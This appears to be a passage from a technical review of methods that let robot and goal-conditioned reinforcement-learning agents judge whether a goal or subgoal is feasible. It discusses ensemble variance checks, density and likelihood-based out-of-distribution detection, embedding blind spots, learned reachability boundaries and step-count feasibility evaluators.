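The variance test cannot reject a skill whose mean value is high enough. Numbers between 0 and 1 with mean m have a variance of at most m(1 − m), so a Pick with a mean value above about 0.89 always passes, whatever the individual networks output. The limit is about 0.86 for Place and 0.94 for Push. The reported gap in variance can therefore hold only approximately in the highest bins, which contain the invalid skills that the planner would rank highest. Separate thresholds for each bin would fit better, and the histograms already contain the numbers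 needed to set them.

Rejecting a skill does little harm here because the planner has alternatives. The language model first proposes five complete plans. If none passes the checks, the planner adds the best of five proposed single skills and tries again from the predicted result. It gives up only when it reaches a maximum plan length. A false alarm therefore usually removes only one of five candidates, whereas in a system that defers to a person it takes up that person's time.

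STAP, a related planner in the thesis, discards a fixed number of the most uncertain plans in each round. This steers the robot toward familiar actions, but STAP cannot reject a task for which every plan is bad, because some plans always remain.

### Planning results and the calibration set

Lin and colleagues tested Text2Motion on six simulated tabletop tasks, with ten random layouts each. It succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 13% for earlier language-based planners, which choose one skill at a time without checking whether it will make later skills impossible. The team gave every planner the same rejection check and reported no comparison without it, so the results do not show how much the check helps. The evidence that the check is needed comes from Agia, who observed that invalid skills were being selected but did not report in the thesis how often.

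Some plans passed every check but failed when the robot carried them out. Three of the tasks required the robot to discover, for example, that a box was out of reach and had to be pulled closer with a hook. On these tasks, a simpler version of the planner, which adds only one skill at a time, found a plan in over 90% of attempts but succeeded in only 40% to 60%, so at least 30% of attempts failed this way. Errors in predicted positions or in the language model's reading of the instruction could have caused some of these failures, so they cannot all be attributed to the variance check.

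Setting the thresholds also requires examples of the invalid skills that the language model will propose. With four skills and a known set of objects, an engineer can write rules to identify invalid skills, such as that the robot cannot pick up tables and must be holding an object before placing it. But those rules could reject Pick(table) without an ensemble. The ensemble is most useful for invalid skills that nobody listed, and the calibration set provides no direct evidence about those.

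Suppose someone fills a familiar box with sand. Pick(box) is still valid under the rules. If the state records only the position and size of each object, the full box and an empty one have the same state, so the eight networks return the same confident values for both.

A conformal threshold would not solve this problem. The planner's queries come from a language model's proposals and a search for high values, so they may not resemble the calibration queries. The bound therefore might not hold even for the kinds of invalid skills that the engineer listed.

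### Agreement on a wrong answer

An ensemble's spread measures how much its answer depends on the random choices made in training, so it can be small even when the answer is far from the truth. Suppose all eight Pick networks have learned that a flat-topped object within reach can be lifted. For a table within reach, all eight might give Pick(table) a value near 0.9. Their variance would be close to zero, and the skill would pass. Adding more networks of the same kind would estimate the spread more precisely but would not remove the shared error.

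Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, use the standard decomposition of prediction error into noise, bias and variance to explain why an ensemble can underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Bias is the error of the average prediction, and variance is the scatter of individual predictions around that average. If the true chance of lifting the table is 0 and an ensemble's eight predictions cluster around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is 0.0001. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty includes only the variance, although better data or a better model could also remove the bias.

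Their experiment shows that this can happen even within the range of the training data. They trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left, and is smooth but noisy on the right. The networks smoothed over the oscillations because regularization, which discourages complicated fits, kept them from learning the true curve. On the left, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty stayed low although its predictions were clearly wrong. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was too high because it included this error as noise in the data. A system that asks for help only when epistemic uncertainty is high would not have asked for help there.

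Ensembles also miss part of the variance because their members usually share a dataset, so their spread does not measure how the predictions would change with a different sample of data. Jiménez and colleagues estimated the full variance by drawing 20 datasets and training 10 networks on each, and found that an ordinary ensemble of 10 networks underestimated it.

Despite these results, ensembles can work outside their training data. Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, trained 40 small networks to reproduce a formula used in simulations of turbulent flow. Outside the training range, the ensemble gave fairly robust uncertainty estimates and scored best of the four methods tested on a measure that penalizes confident errors. This problem is much simpler than predicting the outcome of a robot's actions,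 because the formula has only two inputs and the networks were trained on 80,000 points.

### Missing data and actual error

Evidence from reinforcement learning separates whether disagreement among networks identifies missing data from whether it identifies errors, two questions that a refusal rule tends to merge. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) studies agents that must limit a safety cost and uses five networks, called critics, to predict future cost. The researchers kept 15 trained policies fixed and retrained the critics after removing the 20% of transitions with the largest observations. They trained control critics on the same number of transitions, chosen at random. Disagreement among the critics identified the missing region with an AUROC of 0.753 after the removal, compared with 0.585 in the control. When the researchers instead removed a region defined by a random direction in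 the data, the AUROCs were 0.670 and 0.571.

Disagreement was much less useful for identifying errors. Over 223,607 transitions from the 15 policies, its rank correlation with the size of the prediction error was −0.030, and its AUROC for identifying the worst 10% of errors was 0.520, about the same as guessing. Because these transitions came from the agents' own behavior, the test shows that disagreement is a poor guide to errors on the states an agent ordinarily visits, but it provides little evidence about wholly unfamiliar situations. Disagreement was better at detecting one specific hazard, with an AUROC of 0.868 for transitions where the observation exceeded a fixed limit, though only seven policies had transitions both within and beyond that limit.

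This seems to conflict with the PLATO results on the four-legged robot, where disagreement tended to rise with task difficulty. Part of the explanation may be that PLATO's averages cover whole tasks, while Hou and colleagues scored single transitions. The networks also learn to predict different things. PLATO's networks predict the next state and reward, which are recorded directly in the data. The BCPPO critics all learn from one shared target, the observed cost plus another network's estimate of future cost, so any error in that estimate is passed on to every critic.

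The researchers tested this by training critics on the total cost that actually followed each transition. Removing the region with the largest observations raised the correlation between disagreement and error by 0.128, compared with 0.003 under shared targets. Removing the region defined by a random direction raised it only slightly in both cases (0.030 and 0.051). Shared targets therefore seem to explain only part of the problem.

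### Why independent targets matter

Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) show in *Why So Pessimistic?* that training an ensemble of value networks toward a shared cautious target can produce optimistic value estimates. Many methods use such a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, estimated as the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation. Alternatively, each network can learn from its own estimate of the next state's value, with the standard deviation subtracted only at the end.

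The two methods differ in whether they sum across steps before or after taking the standard deviation. Each network's estimate at a state includes a leftover from its random initialization that training does not remove. These leftovers pass backward from later steps to earlier ones along with the values, with weights that depend on how similarly the network treats the states. Some of the weights can be negative. With independent targets, each network sums its own weighted leftovers, and the penalty is the standard deviation of these sums across the networks. With shared targets, the penalty is the weighted sum of the standard deviations at the separate steps.

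Suppose two steps have leftovers with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and weights of 1 and −0.8. The shared method gives a penalty of 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Subtracting a negative penalty raises the value, so uncertainty makes the agent more likely to act. With independent targets, if the leftovers at the two steps are uncorrelated, the penalty is √(1 + 2.56), or about 1.9. This penalty is a standard deviation, so it cannot be negative and become a bonus. The proof assumes infinitely wide networks, but the shared method also produced a bonus in 221 of 1,000 runs of a small simulation with linear models.

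The shared target has another disadvantage for refusing goals, which follows from the same equations. Because every network learns the same target, differences between their estimates for later steps cancel out, and the spread reflects only how the networks extrapolate at the current state and action. If a goal is 30 steps away and only the last 20 steps cross unfamiliar ground, the networks' estimates may be very close at the start. With independent targets, each network's own estimates for the distant steps carry back to the start, so the spread there can reveal the unfamiliar part of the route.

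Text2Motion avoids this problem because each of its Q-functions predicts the result of a single skill from recorded successes and failures. Its networks still share their architecture and data.

### More diverse members and known failures

MSG, a method by Ghasemipour and colleagues that Yang and colleagues tested on unseen goals, trains separate networks with independent targets. It outperformed earlier methods by a wide margin on difficult maze tasks. Ensemble approximations that use less compute because they don't train fully separate networks did not match it. These results support independent training, but they measure how well the policies performed, not how many bad goals a refusal rule would catch.

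Training ensemble members on different data has limited benefit. Each BCPPO critic learned from a random 80% of the examples in each update, yet the critics' predictions had an average correlation of 0.917. Jiménez and colleagues found that ensembles trained on resampled data also underestimated the full variance. Resampling cannot add examples that the original data lack, so if no recording includes an attempt to pick up a table, no resampled dataset will either.

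They recommend treating an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound, checking for bias separately on held-out data, and combining several kinds of uncertainty estimate. A large spread in the ensemble's predictions is therefore a good reason for a robot to stop, but a small one is not enough reason to proceed.

The most direct way to reject Pick(table) is to train the networks on invalid queries like it. Text2Motion has 100,000 invalid queries per skill, all known to fail, but uses them only to set thresholds. With these in the training data, the networks would learn to give such queries values near 0, and the planner's ordinary scoring would then reject them even if all eight networks agreed.

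Training on known failures, like the calibration set, covers only the kinds of mistake that someone anticipated. An engineer could test how far the protection extends by leaving one kind out of training. For example, the networks could train on attempts to pick up furniture and be tested on attempts to place objects that the robot is not holding. If the networks agree on high values for the attempts left out, no useful threshold on their spread will reject them.

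## Density models of the goals an agent has reached

A density model measures a goal's familiarity more directly than ensemble disagreement, which signals an unfamiliar goal only if separately trained networks happen to extrapolate differently. The model is fitted to the goals the agent has already reached, and it estimates how common goals like a new one are in that experience. An agent could refuse goals with low density, but *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, Chan and colleagues, 2020) used low density to choose goals worth practicing.

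### Practicing rarely reached goals

MEGA is for agents whose target goals are too far away to reach by luck. An agent that starts in one corner of a maze and must reach the opposite corner earns the same reward for every failed attempt, so it learns nothing from them. MEGA has the agent practice goals it has reached before, but only rarely, so that its range gradually expands.

The density model is a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on each reached goal and averages the curves. For n reached goals g₁, …, gₙ with d coordinates each, the estimate at a goal g is

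p̂(g) = (1/n) Σᵢ (2πh²)^(−d/2) exp( −‖g − gᵢ‖² / (2h²) )

where ‖g − gᵢ‖ is the distance between the two goals and h, the bandwidth, sets the width of the curves. Suppose an agent on a line has reached the positions 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and h is 0.1. The density is 2.9 at position 0.1, 0.015 at 0.5 and about 10⁻¹⁴ at 1.0.

MEGA chooses each practice goal as follows.

1. Draw 10,000 reached goals from the agent's records, rescale their coordinates and fit the density estimate to them, with h = 0.1.
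2. Draw 100 candidate goals from the same records.
3. Discard any candidate whose value, as estimated by the agent's value network, is below a cutoff.
4. Give the agent the remaining candidate with the lowest density.

Values are again roughly minus the number of steps left, so the starting cutoff of −3 restricts the agent to goals about three steps away. The cutoff drops by 1 when the agent has reached more than 70% of its goals over the last ten episodes, and rises by 1 when it has reached fewer than 30%. MEGA solved one maze almost 100 times faster than the best earlier method, which had taken about 7.5 million steps.

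The value test is there because low density does not indicate whether the agent can reach a goal. In the example on the line, the density at 0.5 would be the same even with a wall at 0.3. MEGA draws its candidates only from goals the agent has already reached, but some of those are still out of reach in practice. In the tasks where a robot arm moves blocks on a table, the arm often knocked a block onto the floor. This counted as a reached goal with a low density, although the arm could hardly ever repeat it. The agent reached its practice goals in only about half of the episodes on these tasks. On a block-stacking task, its performance began to deteriorate after about 5 million steps because it was pursuing goals off the table. Pitis and colleagues note that an agent choosing its own goals this way may start to choose unsafe ones.

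The value cutoff made little difference in most experiments. It helped considerably when the candidates included the environment's own target goals, which is the case most like a person giving the agent a goal. The agent had never reached those goals, so they had the lowest densities, and without the cutoff the method would have kept choosing them whether or not the agent could reach them.

### Refusing goals with the same model

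To decide whether an agent should refuse a new goal, an engineer would compare the goal's density with a threshold. MEGA only ranks its candidate goals, but a threshold depends on the units. Measuring positions in centimeters instead of meters divides every density in three dimensions by a million. An engineer can handle this by setting the threshold from held-out goals in the same units. A more serious problem is that stretching some parts of the space and squeezing others can change which goals have the lowest density. In a learned embedding, this stretching depends on how the encoder was trained, and Pitis and colleagues foresaw that it could cause trouble for MEGA.

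Density also measures how often the agent has been somewhere, which is a poor guide to how well it does there. If a delivery robot has made 10,000 trips to the kitchen and five to the attic, all successful, a threshold that flags the rarest 5% of goals will flag the attic. Such a threshold would also have flagged the goals on the unseen half of the circle, most of which GOAT reached. A density fitted to goals alone also ignores where the agent starts. Pitis and colleagues point out that if starting positions varied widely, they would have to condition their distributions on the start. Modeling pairs of start and goal would double the number of coordinates.

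Each added coordinate makes density harder to estimate from the same number of recorded goals. Divide a space in which each coordinate runs from 0 to 1 into cells 0.1 wide. With two coordinates there are 100 cells, and 10,000 recorded goals supply 100 per cell on average. With six, the most in any of MEGA's tasks, there are a million cells, so at least 99% of them are empty. With 20, the size of the task vector in PLATO, at most one cell in 10¹⁶ contains a recorded goal. Real goals tend to cluster near a surface with far fewer dimensions, so the problem is less severe than these numbers suggest, but a kernel estimate with a small bandwidth will still return almost zero for many familiar goals. A larger bandwidth avoids that but makes familiar and unfamiliar goals harder to tell apart. Pitis and colleagues expected that larger goal spaces might need a neural density model.

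In *Unsupervised Learning of Goal Spaces for Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration*, Péré, Sigaud and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder on images of moving objects, froze it, and fitted a kernel density estimate to the resulting vectors. A simulated robot arm then sampled its practice goals in that space and explored about as well as it did with a goal space designed by hand. Freezing the encoder matters because if training continues, the vector for a given goal keeps changing and a density threshold set earlier no longer applies.

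In *Imagine Beyond!*, Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025) studied agents that train an image encoder while they explore. With ordinary training, the places the agent visited most dominated the embedding. When the researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to under-represented images, the agents learned to reach much more of each environment. Adding MEGA's rule, with a kernel density estimate on the embeddings, brought no further gain. They attribute this to the corrected encoder already encouraging exploration, which made the rule redundant. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether density in an embedding could identify bad goals.

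### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

Neural density models can handle images with thousands of pixels, so an engineer might apply one directly to a photograph of the goal. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found a serious problem with this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They used a flow, a network that converts images into random noise by reversible steps, so it can compute the exact density of any image. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

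Bits per dimension measures likelihood as the average number of bits needed to encode one color value of one pixel under the model. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs, the kind of image the model was trained on, needed 3.464 bits per dimension, while images of house numbers needed only 2.389. Each image has 3,072 color values, so an average house number took about 3,300 fewer bits to encode than an average photograph. A rule that rejects images with low likelihood would have accepted the house numbers ahead of the photographs.

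The problem also appeared in two other common designs, the variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short vector and reconstructs it, and PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. A flow trained on pictures of clothing also gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing, and one trained on celebrity faces gave house numbers a higher likelihood than faces. But a flow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood. Averaging five separately trained flows gave nearly identical results, so averaging did not help here as it does when value networks disagree.

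Images of a single uniform color received the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. A photograph of a bare white table is nearly uniform, so if a robot were given one as a goal, a model like these would probably rate it as very familiar even if the robot had never cleared a table.

### Typical sets, entropy and likelihood ratios

One explanation is that the most probable inputs need not resemble the inputs a model usually produces. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but in practice it never occurs because sequences with about 600 heads are so much more numerous. The sequences with roughly the expected probability are called the typical set. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested that the house numbers are like the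 all-heads sequence, in a region where density is high but samples almost never fall. In support, they note that the flow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number.

They therefore proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusual in either direction. For a batch of M inputs x₁, …, x_M, the score is

| (1/M) Σₘ −log p(xₘ) − H |

where H is the average of −log p over the training set. The batch is suspicious if the score exceeds a threshold, which they set by computing the same score on many batches of held-out familiar images and taking the 99th percentile.

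With the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and 100% of batches of ten, while falsely flagging about 1% of familiar batches. An agent usually receives one goal at a time, so the weak result for two images is the more relevant one. The test also fails when unfamiliar images have likelihoods similar to those of familiar ones. For a flow trained on faces, CIFAR-10 photographs had almost the same range of likelihoods as new faces. For a PixelCNN trained on clothing, the test flagged only 1% of batches of letters from another dataset, even with 25 letters per batch.

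Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer another explanation, based on how simple the new images are. If images come from a distribution Q, their average log-likelihood under a model P is

average log-likelihood = −KL(Q‖P) − H(Q)

KL(Q‖P) measures how badly P describes Q and is 0 for a perfect match. H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which is high for varied, complicated images and low for simple ones. Only the KL term reflects familiarity, but a large difference in entropy can outweigh it.

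They argue that this also explains why likelihood ratios work better. A likelihood ratio compares the trained model with a reference model R of images in general, such as a model trained on millions of unrelated pictures or an ordinary image-compression program. Subtracting one log-likelihood from the other cancels the entropy. The invented numbers below show the effect.

| Images | KL from trained model | KL from reference model | Entropy | Log-likelihood, trained model | Log-likelihood, reference model | Difference |
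|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 0 | 40 | 100 | −100 | −140 | 40 |
| House numbers | 30 | 10 | 50 | −80 | −60 | −20 |

The trained model alone gives the house numbers a higher score (−80) than the familiar photographs (−100). The difference correctly ranks the familiar photographs higher. The typicality test accounts for the entropy of the training images but not for that of the new ones, so the two terms can offset each other and produce a likelihood that looks ordinary.

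The earlier analysis by Nalisnick and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. Images of house numbers have about the same average color values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. For a simplified type of flow, the researchers showed by approximation that this lower variation alone should raise the house numbers' likelihood, whatever the flow's settings. Making images grayer, which reduces their variation, also raised their likelihood.

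Neither account is complete. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that if a model matched the training images perfectly and no house number could occur among them, it would give house numbers a likelihood of zero. The models gave them high likelihoods, so imperfect fitting is probably part of the cause. Other researchers have traced part of the problem to networks that mostly learn features nearly all images share, such as smooth patches of color.

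Recent work on goal-conditioned agents has not settled this dispute, and it relies on likelihood for less consequential decisions. Castanet and colleagues (2025) use a VAE's approximate likelihood to choose which images to train on more, where a misjudged image wastes only some computation. PLATO (2026) uses ensemble disagreement instead. If an engineer wants to screen goal photographs with a density model, a likelihood ratio seems the best of these options, because it works on single images and does not reward simplicity. But it requires a reference model, and it still measures familiarity rather than the chance of failure.

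### Goals that share an embedding

A detector that works on embeddings depends on what the encoder retains. Suppose an agent moves on a plane, and its training goals have x anywhere from 0 to 10 but y always within 0.1 of 0. The encoder must summarize each goal in a single number. Almost all of the variation, about 99.96% if the goals are spread evenly, is in x, so an encoder trained to lose as little as possible will keep x and drop y:

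φ(x, y) = x

The agent is then given the goal (3, 8). Its embedding is 3, the same as that of the familiar goal (3, 0), so a density model fitted to embeddings assigns both goals the same density and flags either both or neither. A kernel density estimate fitted to the original positions would flag (3, 8), because the nearest training goal is almost 8 units away.

No other function of the embedding can distinguish the two goals, because its input is the same for both. This applies to distance scores, prediction-error scores, and ensembles whose members share the encoder. The policy also receives only the number 3, so it goes to (3, 0) as smoothly as it always does. The agent is therefore falsely confident about a goal that a person would immediately recognize as strange. An agent whose representation omits the coin in CoinRun has the same problem.

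Encoders of this kind are common. A VAE's training loss penalizes each piece of information it stores, so it gains little by storing a factor that hardly varied in training. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, expect a VAE's encoder to "filter out" such factors and its decoder to fill in their usual values.

They treat this as an advantage. Their example is a ground robot trained to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings and then moved to one with black ceilings. A detector of unfamiliar images would flag images from the new building, although ceiling color has nothing to do with collisions. Their method encodes the new image, reconstructs several familiar-looking versions of it, and passes these to networks that predict collisions. If the reconstructions lead to different predictions, the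 robot should be cautious. The black ceiling is reconstructed as white, which doesn't affect the predictions. On simulated data and data from a remote-controlled car, the method improved the tradeoff between driving without help and avoiding crashes for all four uncertainty methods they tried it with.

In the example on the plane, however, the reconstruction of (3, 8) would be about (3, 0), and every prediction based on it would be confident and wrong. The method assumes that familiar and unfamiliar images vary in the same underlying ways and that the encoder can recover them. These assumptions hold for an obstacle in a new place if obstacles moved around in training, but they fail for y.

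Comparing the original goal with its reconstruction would catch this case, because (3, 8) and (3, 0) are 8 units apart. But it would also flag the black ceiling, and McAllister and colleagues found that reconstruction error alone gave a poor tradeoff between safety and autonomy. Nothing in the training data distinguishes an irrelevant detail from one that matters but never varied. An engineer who knows that y matters can make the encoder keep it, or run a second check on the original goal.

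### A learned boundary

An engineer who only wants to know whether a goal is inside the region the agent can occupy can train a classifier instead of estimating a density. Kobanda, Radji and colleagues (2025) train one for maze navigation in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning*. Their planner, ProQ, places 100 landmarks in a learned embedding and plans routes from one to the next. The landmarks repel each other so they spread out, and the classifier keeps them from drifting into walls or out of the maze.

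The difficulty is that recorded data contain only places the agent did reach. ProQ therefore creates negative examples from pairs of recorded states s₁ and s₂. Interpolation picks a random point between them, and extrapolation picks a random point beyond s₁ on the side away from s₂. For the states (2, 2) and (6, 2), the midpoint (4, 2) is a possible interpolated example, and (0, 2) is a possible extrapolated one. The classifier ψ learns to output 1 for recorded states and 0 for synthetic points, by minimizing

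−λ log ψ(recorded) − log(1 − ψ(interpolated)) − log(1 − ψ(extrapolated))

Many synthetic points land in open corridors, where the label 0 is wrong. The weight λ corrects for this. Training raises λ until recorded states score close to 1, and it settled at around 1,000. If p is the density of recorded states at a given location and q is the combined density of synthetic points, the ideal output for this loss is λp / (λp + q). The classifier is therefore a kind of likelihood ratio, with the synthetic points as the reference. With λ = 1,000, a rarely visited corridor scores above 0.5 unless synthetic points outnumber recorded states there by more than 1,000 to 1. A density threshold would be much more likely to reject the corridor.

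Kobanda and colleagues prove that the classifier separates reachable from unreachable states, under these assumptions:

- The reachable region is bounded.
- Every reachable state lies within a small distance ε of a recorded one.
- Synthetic points come within ε of every location around the data, out to a distance equal to the width of the dataset.
- The networks' outputs change only gradually as their inputs change.

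Reachable states then score at least 1 − δ − Cε, where δ is the shortfall allowed on recorded states and C is a constant. States clearly away from the data score at most δ̄ + Cε, where δ̄ is the highest score the trained classifier gives any synthetic point in that area. The guarantee for unreachable states is therefore weak if even one of these negative examples still scores high.

In the mazes, the classifier's map of the reachable area closely followed the walls. When the researchers removed the classifier, many landmarks moved outside the largest maze, and the planner could route the agent through places that do not exist. They show this with a picture and do not report the success rate without the classifier. On the six datasets from ordinary mazes, the full method succeeded 92% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% to 86% for the best of six other methods on each. In a maze with teleporters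 that send the agent to random exits, it did worse than the best alternative, with 43% against 45% on one dataset and 35% against 44% on the other.

ProQ's planner adds the goal's embedding to its landmarks without checking it with the classifier, so a goal inside a wall would still get a route. Comparing ψ(φ(g)) with a threshold before planning would be a simple addition, but these experiments don't measure how many bad goals it would catch.

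Such a check would depend heavily on the recorded states covering everything the agent can reach, and they miss many of the goals an agent might be wrong to refuse. On the plane from the GOAT experiments, (1, 1) and (5, 5) are both in the upper half. Extrapolating from (5, 5) through (1, 1) by the full distance between them gives (−3, −3), in the lower half. If no recording passes near that point, the classifier will learn to reject a goal that the point agent could easily reach.

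Synthetic points can also be too close to the data. In the example where y stays within 0.1 of 0, extrapolation never produces a point with y above 0.3, so the classifier gets no training near (3, 8). The classifier's errors also help to train the encoder, but points that close to the data do little to make it keep y. Drawing negative examples evenly from the whole area around the data, as the proof assumes, would include points near (3, 8) and penalize an encoder that confused them with (3, 0). This takes little compute with two coordinates, but Kobanda and colleagues acknowledge that the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, and that the approach is infeasible for images. Interpolating between two photographs produces a double exposure, and a classifier trained on double exposures could learn to reject them and still accept a sharp photograph of a place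 the robot cannot go.

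## Judging whether a planner's subgoals can be reached

ProQ's classifier gives a place the same score wherever the agent is. That is reasonable in a maze where the agent can always walk back, but some actions can't be undone. After a robot cracks an egg, it can't return to the state where the egg was whole, even though that state is familiar.

Judging whether a target can be reached matters most for planning agents that set their own subgoals. Such an agent has a generator, a learned model that proposes states to aim for on the way to the final goal, and a planner that chooses among them. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, point out that many of these agents treat every generated target as reachable, and that others estimate reachability but often get it wrong. A plan that passes through an impossible target can look better than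 any real plan because it skips the hard part. They propose a feasibility evaluator, a network that learns alongside the agent and rejects targets the agent cannot reach, without changing the planner or the generator.

### Reachable, nonexistent and closed-off targets

The main test world is a grid with a sword, a shield, a monster and patches of lava. The agent moves one cell at a time, and stepping into lava ends the episode. It must collect both items before it approaches the monster, and it can never drop an item. Its states fall into four groups (neither item, sword only, shield only, both), and it can only move from a group with fewer items to one with more.

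Zhao and colleagues sort the generator's targets into three kinds, given here with descriptive names:

- A reachable target is a state that some policy can reach from the current state.
- A nonexistent target is not a state of the environment at all. The generator may draw the agent walled in by lava, or a grid with no agent in it.
- A closed-off target is a real state that the agent cannot reach from where it is now. Picking up the sword closes off every state without the sword.

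Novelty scores may detect nonexistent targets, since these can look strange, but they fail on closed-off ones. An agent that has played many episodes has often been in states without the sword, so a density model fitted to its past states will rate a target state without the sword as common, whatever the agent is holding now. The locked storeroom posed the same problem.

A density model fitted to pairs of earlier and later states would do better, since no episode contains a state with the sword followed by one without it. But it would also flag every reachable pair that no single episode contained. If a delivery robot has driven from the cellar to the hall on one trip and from the hall to the kitchen on another, the pair (cellar, kitchen) is missing from its records, although the robot can make the trip.

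Familiar subgoals also fail when the agent's controller isn't good enough to reach them. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* measured this with a simulated four-legged robot in a giant maze. A guidance setting controls how strongly the planner pulls each subgoal toward the final goal.

| Measure | Guidance 1 | Guidance 3 | Guidance 5 | Guidance 10 |
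|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 46.0% | 69.2% | 56.4% | 27.0% |
| Subgoals valid and reached | 68.8% | 62.1% | 51.6% | 40.6% |
| Valid subgoals | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Distance from the data | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

With guidance at 1, every subgoal was a valid state and the subgoals lay closest to the data, but the robot still failed to reach almost a third of them. Raising the guidance to 3 made the subgoals slightly harder to reach but improved task success by 23 points, presumably because they led more directly to the goal. A planner should therefore not simply pick the most reachable subgoal, because the easiest state to reach usually brings the robot no closer to the goal.

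### Counting the steps to a target

Zhao and colleagues define the feasibility of reaching a target g from state s within τ steps as the probability P(D ≤ τ), where D is the number of steps the agent needs when following its own policy π. If the agent cannot reach the target, D is infinite and the probability is 0 for every τ, even if an ideal agent could reach it. This definition suits decisions about refusing, which should depend on the agent's own skill.

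The evaluator learns D from recorded moves, as follows.

1. Take a recorded move from s to s′ and pair it with a target g.
2. If s′ satisfies g, the number of steps remaining at s′ is 0.
3. If the episode ended at s′ without satisfying g, the number remaining is infinite.
4. Otherwise, use the evaluator's current estimate at s′.
5. Add 1 for the move itself, and shift the estimate at s toward the result.

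The evaluator doesn't need targets labeled as reachable or unreachable. If a target is three steps away, the estimates settle at 0 on arrival and at 1, 2 and 3 going backward. If a target is unreachable, no move ever produces that 0, so the estimates keep rising. Suppose the evaluator initially estimates that some sword-free state is 3 steps from every state with the sword. The next round of updates raises the estimates to 4, the round after that to 5, and so on without limit. Episodes that end in lava raise the estimates faster because they supply an infinite value directly.

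The evaluator outputs a histogram with 16 bins, one for each distance from 1 to 15 steps and a last bin for anything longer. An estimate that keeps growing ends up in the last bin. Suppose the histogram gives a probability of 0.50 to 3 steps, 0.25 to 4, 0.15 to 5 and 0.10 to the last bin. The probability of arriving is then 0.75 within 4 steps and 0.90 within 5. The same network can therefore serve a planner that looks 1 step ahead and another that looks 15 steps ahead.

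Unlike a novelty score, this output gives the probability of failure needed for the abstention rule p × C > c. In the example, that probability is 0.25 with a limit of 4 steps, and an engineer can use it as p to decide whether the agent should ask a question. Zhao and colleagues measured the evaluator's error in the expected number of steps, but did not report whether its probabilities are accurate, for example whether the agent reaches 75% of the targets to which the evaluator assigns 75%.

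The last bin also mixes impossible targets with reachable ones 16 or more steps away. Opposite corners of a 12 by 12 grid are 22 moves apart even without lava, so the planner cannot distinguish some reachable targets from impossible ones. It can work around this by chaining nearer targets, but an agent that checked a person's goal in a single query would need more bins.

### Training on targets the agent never reached

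Agents of this type usually train on relabeled goals taken from later in the same episode, so the agent reached the goal in every training pair. The evaluator is therefore never trained to assign large distances to unreachable goals, and its outputs for them are extrapolations from successes. Text2Motion's value networks had a similar training gap for Pick(table). Zhao and colleagues argue that more training of the same kind would not close the gap.

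Some agents draw targets from the whole episode, including states before the current one. This adds a few targets the agent can no longer reach, such as its position before it took the sword. But an episode in which the agent takes the sword first never contains a state with only the shield, and short episodes cover little of the grid.

The researchers therefore add two kinds of training pair. In the first, the generator proposes a target and the evaluator trains on it, whether or not it can be reached. This exposes the evaluator to nonexistent targets and to any real but unreachable ones the generator produces, but it requires running the generator during training.

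The second kind takes targets from other episodes of the same task. Suppose the agent took the shield first in one episode and the sword first in another. Pairing a sword-only state from the second episode with a shield-only target from the first gives the evaluator an unreachable target, even though both states are ordinary. Many pairs built this way are reachable, and they teach the evaluator about distances longer than a short episode covers. The update rule separates reachable targets from unreachable ones by whether the step count ends.

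In the standard mixture, 50% of the pairs come from the same episode, 25% from other episodes and 25% from the generator. Same-episode pairs make up the largest share because a planner depends most on accurate distances to nearby reachable targets. When the total number of training pairs is fixed, adding pairs with impossible targets leaves fewer pairs for learning these distances.

### Fewer false plans in the grid worlds

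Zhao and colleagues ran eight sets of experiments, with 20 random seeds each. Four attached the evaluator to agents that plan while acting, two attached it to an agent that plans only to improve its training, and two tested the distance estimates alone. Half of the sets used the sword-and-shield grid, and the other half used a simpler lava grid, where the agent in effect starts with both items, so no target can become unreachable.

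For the sword-and-shield experiments, each agent trained on 50 fixed grids for 1.5 million interactions. The researchers then tested the planners on 80 newly generated grids, 20 at each of four lava densities, with the agent starting as far from the monster as possible and holding nothing. The grids are small enough to compute the true distance between any two states, so the researchers could tell which targets were impossible.

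The first planner, Skipper, generates a set of candidate targets, estimates the distances between them and plans a route over the resulting graph. About 3% of its generator's targets were nonexistent and about 5% were closed off. Even these low rates matter because a planner considers many candidates at once. If 8% are bad and the planner considers 20 independent candidates, at least one is bad 81% of the time. A planner looking for shortcuts will choose a bad target if its estimated distance is falsely short.

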